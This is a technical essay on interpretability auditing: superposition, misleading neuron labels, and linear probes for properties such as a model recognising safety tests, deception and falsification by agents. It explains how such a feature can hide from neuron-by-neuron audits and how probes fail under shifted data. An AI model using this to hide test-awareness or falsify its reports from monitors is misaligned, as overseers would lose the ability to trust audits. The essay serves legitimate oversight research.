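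The properties included 21 compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. Many single neurons could distinguish a compound from other word pairs that shared one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations came from a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those examples would not include either English phrase.

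For "social security", the researchers found three neurons that all fired on the phrase but otherwise tended to fire on different things. None of them identified the phrase reliably on its own, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. These neurons were in the early layers, which also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an idealised model of phrase detection in superposition predicts.

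This fits the theory well, partly because word pairs are unusually easy to store in superposition. A given token can complete only one word pair, so two of these features are never active at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues expected subtler properties to be harder to store this way, because the model may have to weigh many small pieces of evidence and treat the result as a matter of degree. They found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that seemed dedicated to broad properties of a text's context, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. The signal "this conversation is a safety test" is more like these context features than like a word pair, so it might well have its own neuron.

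Even then, switching that neuron off might have little effect. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The researchers also couldn't prove that any neuron responded to only one feature, because a search through random text can miss very rare features.

The compound-word experiment did not establish that the model had more features than neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues say is required to demonstrate superposition conclusively. They inferred this from what models know. GPT-3, for example, has about five million neurons and probably knows of more people than that, and they argued that the model must recognise each name to supply the right facts. This is a plausible estimate of what the model needs to recognise, but nobody has identified the corresponding features. Shi and colleagues also point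 out that "social security" could be a combination of finer features that each have their own neuron.

In a newer test, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) used 1,500 two-word phrases to compare neurons with the units of transcoders, which are wide, sparse substitutes for MLP blocks. For each phrase, they selected the best unit of each kind and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder units and for close to 0% with neurons. Yet classifiers built on neurons detected the phrases with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The neurons contained the information, but hardly any phrase was a neuron's strongest trigger.

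An auditor would see this pattern if the model used superposition. The pattern is weaker evidence that the model itself has a feature for each phrase, because a transcoder is a separately trained network. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoder units that did not match neurons varied more between training runs.

In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token, the neurons' score rose to 20.1%. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' earlier prediction that such models would have less superposition, but the result comes from one model and one kind of feature.

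In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that two networks with identical features can appear dissimilar if each compresses the features differently. In pretrained image and language models, they found more similarity between directions recovered by sparse autoencoders than between raw activations, which they call consistent with superposition. Their similarity measures ignore rotations, so merely rotating perpendicular features would not produce this gap. The autoencoders might contribute to it, for instance by discarding parts of the activations in which the models differ.

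Features are easiest to count at the final step of a language model, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. Vocabularies are usually much larger than the width of the residual stream, so if tokens count as features, the features usually outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a toy-model analysis that predicts the loss from this crowding should fall in proportion to 1/width. A fit to open language models gave a power of 0.91, fairly close to the predicted 1. But this analysis covers only the final step, where the coordinates are not neurons.

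The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact". That seems right for the claim that these models have more features than neurons. Toy models prove that training can pack features together, and the theory proves that real layers have room for it. The experiments on phrases are good evidence that early layers use the same neurons for many fine-grained features, but no experiment described here has counted more features than neurons in an MLP block of a trained language model.

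### How finely to divide concepts

Perhaps no such count is possible, because the number of features depends on how finely we divide concepts. "Athlete" can be one feature, or a dozen if each sport has its own. Gurnee and colleagues note that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Someone who wants premise 3 to be true can keep dividing concepts until there are enough features.

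Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature without committing to any of them. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, which makes premise 3 trivially true of every network. For example, a layer with one neuron for "cat" and one for "car" would also have the features "cat or car" and "cat but not car", although an auditor could work these out from the two labels. Under the second, only properties that people understand are features, which they found too narrow. They preferred the third, under which a property is a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron for it. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and an auditor would need a much larger network to apply it.

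Requiring that a decoder can recover each feature is not enough either. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a decoder can read every pairwise combination of input features from suitable networks with random weights. A thousand input features form 499,500 pairs, so an untrained network could pass a test for more readable features than neurons without using any of those features.

A meaningful count would include only properties that affect the model's behaviour and that the auditor cannot work out from the labels of other neurons. The individual people in the GPT-3 example might qualify, since an auditor who knows that a name is French and belongs to a scientist still cannot tell whose name it is. "Living female footballer" would not qualify in a model with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football.

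The objection therefore weakens premise 3 but doesn't refute it. It is strongest for broad properties such as deception, where one auditor may count one feature and another hundreds. It also shows that an auditor can learn little about a particular property from the total number of features. In the layer with 16,384 features and 4,096 neurons, every feature relevant to safety could be among the quarter that have their own neurons.

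### Neurons shared with room to spare

Features can also share neurons in a network with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues on one way this can happen, called incidental polysemanticity. Each feature's weights start at random, and training may strengthen whichever neuron happens to respond to the feature most. If the same neuron initially responds most to two features, both may end up sharing it. Noise in the network, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, can then keep them together. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

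Such collisions can be common even in a wide layer. If each of 100 features were assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features would share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused. An auditor therefore can't infer from shared neurons alone that a layer has no unused neurons left.

The reason features share neurons makes little immediate difference to an audit of a finished model, because a label that names only one of a neuron's two features misses the other either way. The reason matters more to a developer who wants to make the next model easier to inspect. If features share neurons because the layer has too few, a wider layer should reduce the sharing, as the mixture-of-experts result tentatively suggests. If the sharing is an accident of the starting weights, the layer is already wide enough, and the developer would have to change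 how training begins or which solutions it favours.

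## How a neuron-by-neuron audit goes wrong

According to the argument's fourth premise, a neuron's label can reveal more about a dangerous feature the more closely the neuron's activation tracks that feature. But a single neuron's activation may track the feature very little, even when the layer as a whole represents it clearly.

### One feature across 4,096 neurons

Suppose an MLP block has 4,096 neurons, and the model stores "this conversation is a safety test" along a direction with an equal component, 1/64, on each neuron. Each neuron's activation also varies for reasons unrelated to this feature. Assume this noise follows a bell curve, is independent across neurons, and has the same standard deviation in each. When the conversation is a safety test, the activation vector shifts by 8 noise standard deviations along the feature direction.

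Each neuron then moves by 8/64, or 0.125 standard deviations. A common measure of how well such a signal separates two cases is AUC, the probability that a random test conversation gives a higher value than a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart,

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A single neuron has d = 0.125 and therefore an AUC of 0.535.

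The dot product of the activation vector with the feature direction has d = 8. The 4,096 small shifts add up, while the independent noise mostly cancels, so the dot product is no noisier than a single neuron. Its AUC is within one hundred-millionth of 1. An auditor who reads the neurons one at a time gets 4,096 nearly useless signals, but a probe trained on labelled conversations of both kinds could combine them to tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly.

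Switching off a few neurons also has little effect. Ten neurons contribute 10/4,096 of the shift, so setting them to zero removes 0.24% of it.

Even spreading is the extreme case. For a shift of a given length, no other arrangement leaves the most informative neuron with so little information. The figures change quickly if fewer neurons carry the feature in equal parts:

| Neurons carrying the feature | Shift in each, in standard deviations | AUC of one of them | Shift removed by switching off up to ten of them | Safety tests among the top 20 excerpts |
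|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 0.535 | 0.24% | 0.3 on average |
| 64 | 1 | 0.760 | 15.6% | 4 on average |
| 4 | 4 | 0.998 | 100% | 20 |

The last column imitates OpenAI's labelling method. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that OpenAI ran the model on 50,000 excerpts and based each explanation on the top 20. In this column, 1% of the excerpts are assumed to come from safety tests. A neuron with no connection to the feature would then have an average of 0.2 such excerpts in its top 20, and nobody would notice the difference between that and 0.3. Neuron-level inspection works well when four neurons carry the feature, because every excerpt the auditor reads comes from a safety test, and switching off the four neurons removes the feature completely.

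Real features can lie anywhere between these cases. For instance, the addition that Feucht and colleagues traced in a Llama model relied on 28 neurons. The noise in a real layer comes mostly from other features, and it may be correlated across neurons. If the noise in every pair of the 4,096 neurons had a correlation of just 0.01, the noise along the feature direction would be about 6.5 times as large, and the AUC of the full direction would fall to about 0.81. The example therefore proves only that a layer could hold a feature that is easy to detect from the whole activation vector but almost undetectable from any single neuron.

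### Features that no label names

If the safety-test feature is spread evenly across all 4,096 neurons, an auditor could label every neuron correctly and still miss the feature. The feature barely changes any single neuron's activation, so each label would describe whatever else affects that neuron.

The explanations that OpenAI generated for neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 gave researchers reason to think that single neurons were a poor unit to inspect. The vast majority of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Scores were worse in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggested that some neurons might represent many distinct concepts, and that others might represent a single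 concept for which people have no word.

OpenAI also searched for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI started with a random direction in layer 10, then alternated between having GPT-4 explain the direction and adjusting it to fit the explanation better. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. This comparison favours the directions, because only they were optimised for the score. The result is good evidence that directions with simple descriptions exist away from the neuron axes, but much weaker evidence that the model uses them.

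In 2024, Choi and colleagues' labels for Llama neurons scored much better. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since re-examined 500 randomly chosen neurons of GPT-2 XL and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The 1.7% and the 70% measure different things, but the low scores of 2023 probably reflected weak tools as well as unreadable neurons. Better tools would not have helped in the evenly spread case, where every label is already correct.

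### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

An auditor can also write a wrong label for a neuron that tracks the dangerous feature closely. A safety test moves each of the four neurons in the last row of the table by 4 standard deviations. Suppose German text moves one of them by 8, and is as common in the corpus as safety tests are. The top 20 excerpts will then all be German, and the auditor will label the neuron "German text", which fits every excerpt on the list. Yet the neuron still separates safety tests from other conversations with an AUC of about 0.99.

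Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that labels inferred from a coordinate's highest-scoring sentences can depend strongly on the corpus. They ran BERT, a language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset with the highest value on a given coordinate. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each list suggested a clear but different label.

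To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in lists of top sentences for 25 randomly chosen coordinates and 33 random directions, mixed with lists of random sentences. They did not know which lists contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the lists of random sentences. Across the four datasets, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

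Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentence furthest along a direction usually has neighbours on the same subject. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentence in one has little to do with the furthest in another. A few meanings held across all four datasets. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given coordinate for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs, but this happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs.

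These coordinates belong to BERT's final embedding, which has no privileged basis, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. Random directions produced the illusion just as often. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting top examples from one corpus, but little evidence about whether neurons are worse than other directions. An auditor who labels neurons using web text still faces this problem, because web text contains few safety tests. OpenAI similarly warned that its own explanations describe a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

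Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that had high scores from OpenAI. One label was "days of the week", but its neuron fired on a sentence about Wednesday and not on one about Thursday. It also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across all 300 labels, OpenAI's score was almost unrelated to how well a label did in the test, with a correlation of −0.1. Because all of these labels had high scores, the test doesn't show whether the score can separate good explanations from very bad ones.

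Some of these errors come from how the labels are worded. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell whether this covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza or both. An auditor who searches the labels for "deception" may have the same trouble interpreting a match.

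Other studies looked at weaker activations directly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small share of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the top examples and cannot be reliably predicted from them. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of giving it a single label. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) includes a case closer to an audit, in which a model was known to have learned a particular bias. The strongest activations gave no sign of the bias, but examples from the middle of the range did.

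This weakness also affects how researchers check labels. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, argues that crowdsourced evaluations of labels are unreliable because they typically show people only the highest-activating inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also warns against relying on such examples alone to identify a network's basic units of computation.

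Newer models still show a gap between strong and weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as readable as transcoder units when judged only on their strongest activations. When they sampled the whole range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably further than the transcoder units' scores. How much this matters for an audit depends on what the weak activations contain. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), thinks they are mostly responses to related things, such as stories of other voyages for a neuron that detects the *Titanic*. A label that misses those would be incomplete but still useful to an auditor, unlike the label "German text" on a neuron that also tracks safety tests.

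### Switching off neurons without removing the feature

Suppose the auditor somehow learns that the 4,096 neurons carry the safety-test feature and starts switching them off. With half of them off, the other 2,048 still separate tests from ordinary conversations with an AUC of 0.99997. The auditor would have to switch off all but about 58 neurons to lower the AUC to 0.75, and the block would lose nearly everything else it computes long before that.

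Huang and colleagues also ran their test of control, which gave neurons their values from another prompt, on large groups of neurons. They chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of OpenAI's explanations. For each concept, they gave the model tasks it could already do perfectly, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by how confidently GPT-4's labels matched the concept, and by how closely the neurons' measured activations tracked the relevant words. For each ranking, they swapped the values of the top 1% of neurons, then of larger shares.

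Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for labels about numbers, which did better than chance but still far worse than choosing by measured activations. An engineer deciding which neurons to edit would therefore have gained almost nothing from the labels on most tasks.

Poor labels alone cannot explain the results, because the ranking by measured activations did not use labels. That ranking was much more effective, but it still needed many neurons. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. Middle and later layers affected the answers only when the researchers changed several consecutive layers together. They found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. This is fairly direct evidence that GPT-2 XL spreads such information across many neurons, at least for the few concepts they tried.

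A neuron may also carry information that the model does not use. Huang and colleagues distinguish between a concept that a neuron encodes, meaning its activation tracks the concept, and one that the model uses through that neuron. OpenAI's labels describe only what makes a neuron fire. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Switching it off would have different effects in the two cases, but the label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both.

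### A report with nothing to flag

An audit that finds no suspicious neuron can support a finding of safety only if it missed no relevant feature, which is the fifth premise. Building models whose neurons are easier to read may not ensure this, because an experiment at Anthropic suggests that doing so could make some features harder to see.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a language model's MLP blocks with one they called SoLU:

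SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting the most weight. Multiplying a layer's activations by their softmax weights leaves a single strong activation nearly unchanged but shrinks a pattern spread over many neurons. In a layer with four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This favors representing each feature with its own neuron.

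With this change alone, the SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models that were 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, a step that rescales the whole activation vector to a standard size.

Human evaluators examined 60 neurons from the ordinary version and 60 from the SoLU version of each of five models, without knowing which version a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the readable share rose from about 35% in the ordinary version to about 60% in the SoLU version. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

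The LayerNorm may explain how the models became more readable without losing performance. When SoLU shrinks a spread-out pattern, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again, so the rest of the model can still use features that look negligible in the activations evaluators saw. To check this, Elhage and colleagues took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand excerpts from across its range, some by the activations before the LayerNorm and some by those after it. Among weak activations, unrelated excerpts were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single neuron and one researcher did the sorting informally, knowing which excerpts were which. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could get "a false sense that one understands all the features".

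They later became more pessimistic about the readability measure because it covers only strong activations. In their experience, a neuron's readability at strong activations is a poor guide to its readability across the rest of its range, especially once researchers optimise for readable strong activations. A developer who trained a model to pass neuron-level inspection would be doing something very similar.

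An auditor could understand each neuron and still miss what several neurons do together. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately silly example from Neel Nanda, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. An auditor could label both neurons correctly and see nothing alarming. There are also too many combinations to check them all, since even 4,096 neurons form about 8.4 million pairs.

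### Finding a harmful neuron and finding none

Good single-neuron results are still useful despite these errors. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. In a one-layer model, a neuron's weights directly give its effect on the output, and this neuron's weights made random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. The same explanation therefore fits both what makes the neuron fire and what it does to the output. In image models, researchers used seven lines of evidence across two papers to establish that a handful of neurons detect curves. That is far more work than an auditor could do for every neuron, but it would be reasonable for a few alarming ones.

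A neuron labelled "deception" may respond to crime novels, or to users who ask about phishing emails, and play no part in any deception by the model. Before treating such an alarming label as a finding, the auditor should test the neuron on texts outside the labelling corpus, look at its weak activations, and change its value to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the neuron passes these tests and promotes harmful behaviour, the auditor has found a real problem, even if they missed many other features.

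Finding no such neuron is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous feature before the audit. The inspection flags a neuron 30% of the time if the feature is there and 1% of the time if it isn't. A flagged neuron then raises the probability of a dangerous feature from 10% to 77%, but a clean report lowers it only to 7.3%. If the model spreads the feature evenly over thousands of neurons, the inspection is no more likely to flag a neuron when the feature is there than when it isn't, and a clean report leaves the probability at 10%. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean report would lower the probability below 1% only if the inspection caught more than 91% of dangerous features.

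An auditor cannot directly measure that detection rate on the model being audited, because that would require knowing which dangerous features the model has. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda raises the same difficulty for interpretability in general. He still recommends interpretability as part of a portfolio of safety methods, since a sufficiently capable model could also get around tests of its behaviour. Inspecting neurons can contribute to that portfolio by producing leads that other methods would miss, as long as nobody treats a lack of leads as a pass.

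## Probes that test for a property named in advance

An auditor who suspects a property can skip the neuron labels and look for that property in the whole activation vector. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors from inputs that people have labelled as having or lacking the property. To build a probe for "this conversation is a safety test", the auditor runs the model on conversations that are safety tests and conversations that aren't, records one layer's activation vector for each, and trains the classifier to separate the two sets.

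The simplest rule is the difference-in-means probe. If μ₁ is the average activation vector over the safety tests and μ₀ the average over the other conversations, then

w = μ₁ − μ₀

score = w · h

where h is the activation vector of a new conversation. The auditor flags the conversation if its score is above a threshold, such as the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Logistic regression also takes a dot product, but it converts the result into a probability p and chooses the weights by minimising a loss:

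p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a safety test and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the training conversations. Researchers usually add a penalty on the squared length of w so that the probe fits fewer chance patterns in the training set.

Difference-in-means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose neuron 1 carries the property's value plus some noise, and neuron 2 carries only the same noise. The two classes' average activations differ only in neuron 1, so the difference-in-means probe uses neuron 1 alone and picks up its noise. Logistic regression can learn the weights (1, −1), which cancel the noise. This makes it more accurate, but its direction is wrong because the feature direction is (1, 0). An accurate linear probe therefore reaches L2 (accessibility) on the scale of Shi and colleagues, but not L3 (identification).

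Neither method needs the property to line up with a neuron. In the French contract layer, the activation vectors average (1.061, 0.354) for the two French texts and (0.354, −0.354) for the two English texts. The difference, after rounding, is (0.71, 0.71), which is the French direction, even though each neuron mixes French with contracts. Rotating every activation vector in the layer would rotate w with them and leave every score the same. This also holds for logistic regression with a penalty on squared length. The scores can change if the auditor limits how many neurons the probe may use, because the probe then depends on the neuron axes.

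### A hundred conversations of each kind

In the 4,096-neuron example, a safety test shifts every neuron by 0.125 standard deviations of its noise. Suppose the auditor has 100 safety tests and 100 ordinary conversations, and first tests each neuron separately.

The difference between two averages of 100 values each has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.141, so a true shift of 0.125 is 0.88 standard errors. At the usual 5% significance level, about 205 of the 4,096 neurons would pass by chance even if none carried the feature, so the auditor divides 5% by 4,096. A neuron must then show a difference of at least 4.37 standard errors to pass. With a true shift of 0.125, it does so with probability 0.00024, so about one of the 4,096 neurons is flagged. That neuron is no more informative than the rest, with a true AUC of 0.535, and it passed because the sample exaggerated its shift about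 fivefold.

The difference-in-means probe uses the same 200 conversations much better:

1. The true shift has length 8, so it contributes 8² = 64 to the squared length of w.
2. Sampling error has a variance of 0.02 on each neuron and contributes about 4,096 × 0.02 = 81.9.
3. The error is almost perpendicular to the true shift, so the squared length of w is about 145.9 and its length about 12.1.
4. The cosine between w and the true direction is 8/12.1, or about 0.66.
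5. Along w, fresh safety tests and fresh ordinary conversations are 8 × 0.66 = 5.3 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of Φ(5.3/√2), or about 0.9999.

More than half of the squared length of w is error, but this barely affects the probe because the error points in a random direction along which the two kinds of conversation hardly differ. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe catches more than 99.8% of safety tests. Even with only ten conversations of each kind, the AUC would be about 0.94. These figures, like the neuron-by-neuron ones, assume that the noise is independent across neurons.

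For the one property it tests, a probe therefore overcomes the second premise, misalignment with neurons. The third premise, that a layer has more features than neurons, is also less of an obstacle, because a dot product can still read this property if interference stays small. The fourth premise no longer applies, because the auditor isn't reading neurons one at a time.

Probes do not affect the fifth premise, that a finding of safety requires complete coverage. Even a probe that perfectly detects when a model believes it is in a safety test gives no information about a hidden loyalty that nobody thought to look for. The auditor must name the property and supply correctly labelled examples, and a model's internal states are harder to label than whether a text is in French. An auditor can record whether a conversation was a test, but that label will be wrong if the model mistook a test for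 an ordinary conversation, or the reverse.

### Correlates of the label and unfamiliar inputs

A probe may separate its training examples by something other than the property it is named for. If every French text in the training set is a contract and every English text a novel, the difference in means for the French contract layer is (1.41, 0), the sum of the French and contract directions. This probe separates the training texts perfectly. But it gives a French novel and an English contract the same score, 1, which is halfway between the scores of the two training classes, so it cannot distinguish them.

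What a probe detects depends largely on the choice of negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. It may detect anything political if the training set contains only people's names, or people in general if the negative examples are random words.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that the AI-written texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. They trained a logistic regression probe on this dataset to tell the two apart. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

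*Probing is not enough* describes a case even closer to the safety-test example. A probe meant to detect whether a model was aware of being monitored had a perfect AUC of 1.00, which fell to 0.50 when the author removed a single tag from the prompt. Removing a random stretch of the prompt of the same length barely changed the AUC, so the probe had been detecting the tag.

An auditor can check this with a shifted test set, in which the property stays the same while its likely correlates change. For the French probe, the set would contain French novels and English contracts. A probe that passes does not depend on the correlates the auditor varied, but it may depend on others.

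More varied training data can fix some failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes with standard training were fragile and seemed to do worse on larger models. After training on text in several styles, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen, in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model. Kumar concluded that the narrow training data had caused the failures, including the apparent effect of size. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes for conversations that might lead to significant harm also worked well on varied real data, even though they were trained only on synthetic data.

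### Information the model does not use

Like a single neuron, a whole activation vector can carry information that the model does not use. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested probes on pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. On kinds of flaw the probe had not been trained on, it scored the flawed function higher in 61% to 67% of pairs. When asked directly, the models judged both functions correctly in only 1% to 13% of pairs, and otherwise gave both the same verdict. The comparison favors the probe, which only had to rank the two functions and would have been right half the time by guessing. Its lead over the best prompting method was narrow and not always significant. Still, the models' written verdicts left out some information that their activations contained.

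A model may represent that a conversation is a test and behave no differently, in which case a positive probe result would mislead an auditor about its behaviour. But the model may also start using that information later, after further training or in a new situation.

The check is an intervention in which the auditor changes the activations along the probe's direction and measures the model's behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* describes a successful one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They ran a model on pairs of prompts, one asking it to do a task honestly and the other asking it to do the same task dishonestly, and used the activations to find an "honesty" direction. Adding this direction made the model more honest even when the prompt asked it to lie, and subtracting it made the model lie more. This is evidence that the direction can influence behaviour, but it does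 not establish L5 (causal deployment), because a large artificial change may not act through the model's usual pathway.

Interventions based on a probe often fail even when the probe detects the property it tests for. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The probes could flag likely errors before the model began to answer, but changing the activations along the probes' directions did not correct the errors in any of seven models. In models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as the probes did.

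Such a failure does not prove that the model ignores the information, because a direction accurate enough to detect a property can be far too inaccurate to remove it. Suppose the auditor in the 4,096-neuron example subtracts the component along the difference-in-means direction. Because the cosine is only 0.66, a shift of 8 × √(1 − 0.66²), or about 6 standard deviations, remains in other directions. A later layer could still use it to recognise safety tests with an AUC of about 0.99999. With 10,000 conversations of each kind, the cosine would rise to 0.994 and the remaining shift would fall to 0.9 standard deviations.

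### Properties that a linear probe cannot read

Some properties have no direction for a linear probe to find. One example in the French contract layer is "French or a contract, but not both". The two texts that have this property produce (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which average to (0.71, 0). The two that lack it produce (1.41, 0) and (0, 0), which have the same average. The difference in means is therefore zero, and no linear weights achieve an AUC above 0.5. A small neural network used as a probe could easily separate the two groups.

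But such a flexible probe may compute the property itself. The layer stores French and contracts separately, and nothing in the example suggests that the model ever combines them in this way.

Control tasks help to separate what the model has computed from what the probe has learned by itself. The auditor keeps the same activation vectors but replaces the real labels with arbitrary but consistent ones, for example by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If the probe does as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the model. If it does much better on the real labels, memorisation alone cannot explain the result. Control tasks do not show whether the model uses the property, and finding that out requires an intervention.

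Auditors should also judge a linear probe only by its performance on conversations it wasn't trained on. With 200 conversations and 4,096 neurons, logistic regression can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the auditor shuffles the labels.

### Raw activations against learned latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. If one of its units, called latents, matched the property being tested for, a probe built on latents might need fewer examples than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball.

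For each task, the SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The other probes applied five methods, including logistic regression, to raw activations. The researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They then compared the chosen methods on separate test data, so the test results could not influence the choice.

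With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes as an option slightly lowered average performance. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings.

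They also often did worse than logistic regression on eight shifted test sets. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

An earlier experiment on a single dataset gave SAE probes a slight advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues nearly reproduced that apparent advantage on 60 of their datasets. When they let the SAE probes combine latents from every token instead of only the last, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could also combine tokens effectively.

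Shabalin and Piotrowski later extended the comparison on the 113 tasks to neurons and transcoders. The most active neurons on each input matched or beat the learned units of all eight transcoders they tried.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the opposite for one practical task, detecting personal information in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. SAE probes trained on synthetic data transferred to real data much better than other probes did. Goodfire develops interpretability tools commercially, and a single task can differ from the average of 113, so the result is a reason to try both kinds of probe but only weak evidence that latents work better in general.

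### Error rates and deployed monitors

A probe can have a high AUC and still detect few cases at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents working under pressure. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with the same AUC would have caught about 71% at 1%.

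If one run in 1,000 contained falsification and the 2% rate applied to whole runs, then among 10,000 runs the probe would catch about six of the ten with falsification and raise about 200 false alarms.

The *AgentDecept* probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts from Gemini agents. The probe could therefore detect falsification that showed in the transcript, but not a secret that existed only in Gemini's activations.

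*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the residual stream of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those in the table below were trained only on short prompts. The last row gives the results of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify each prompt.

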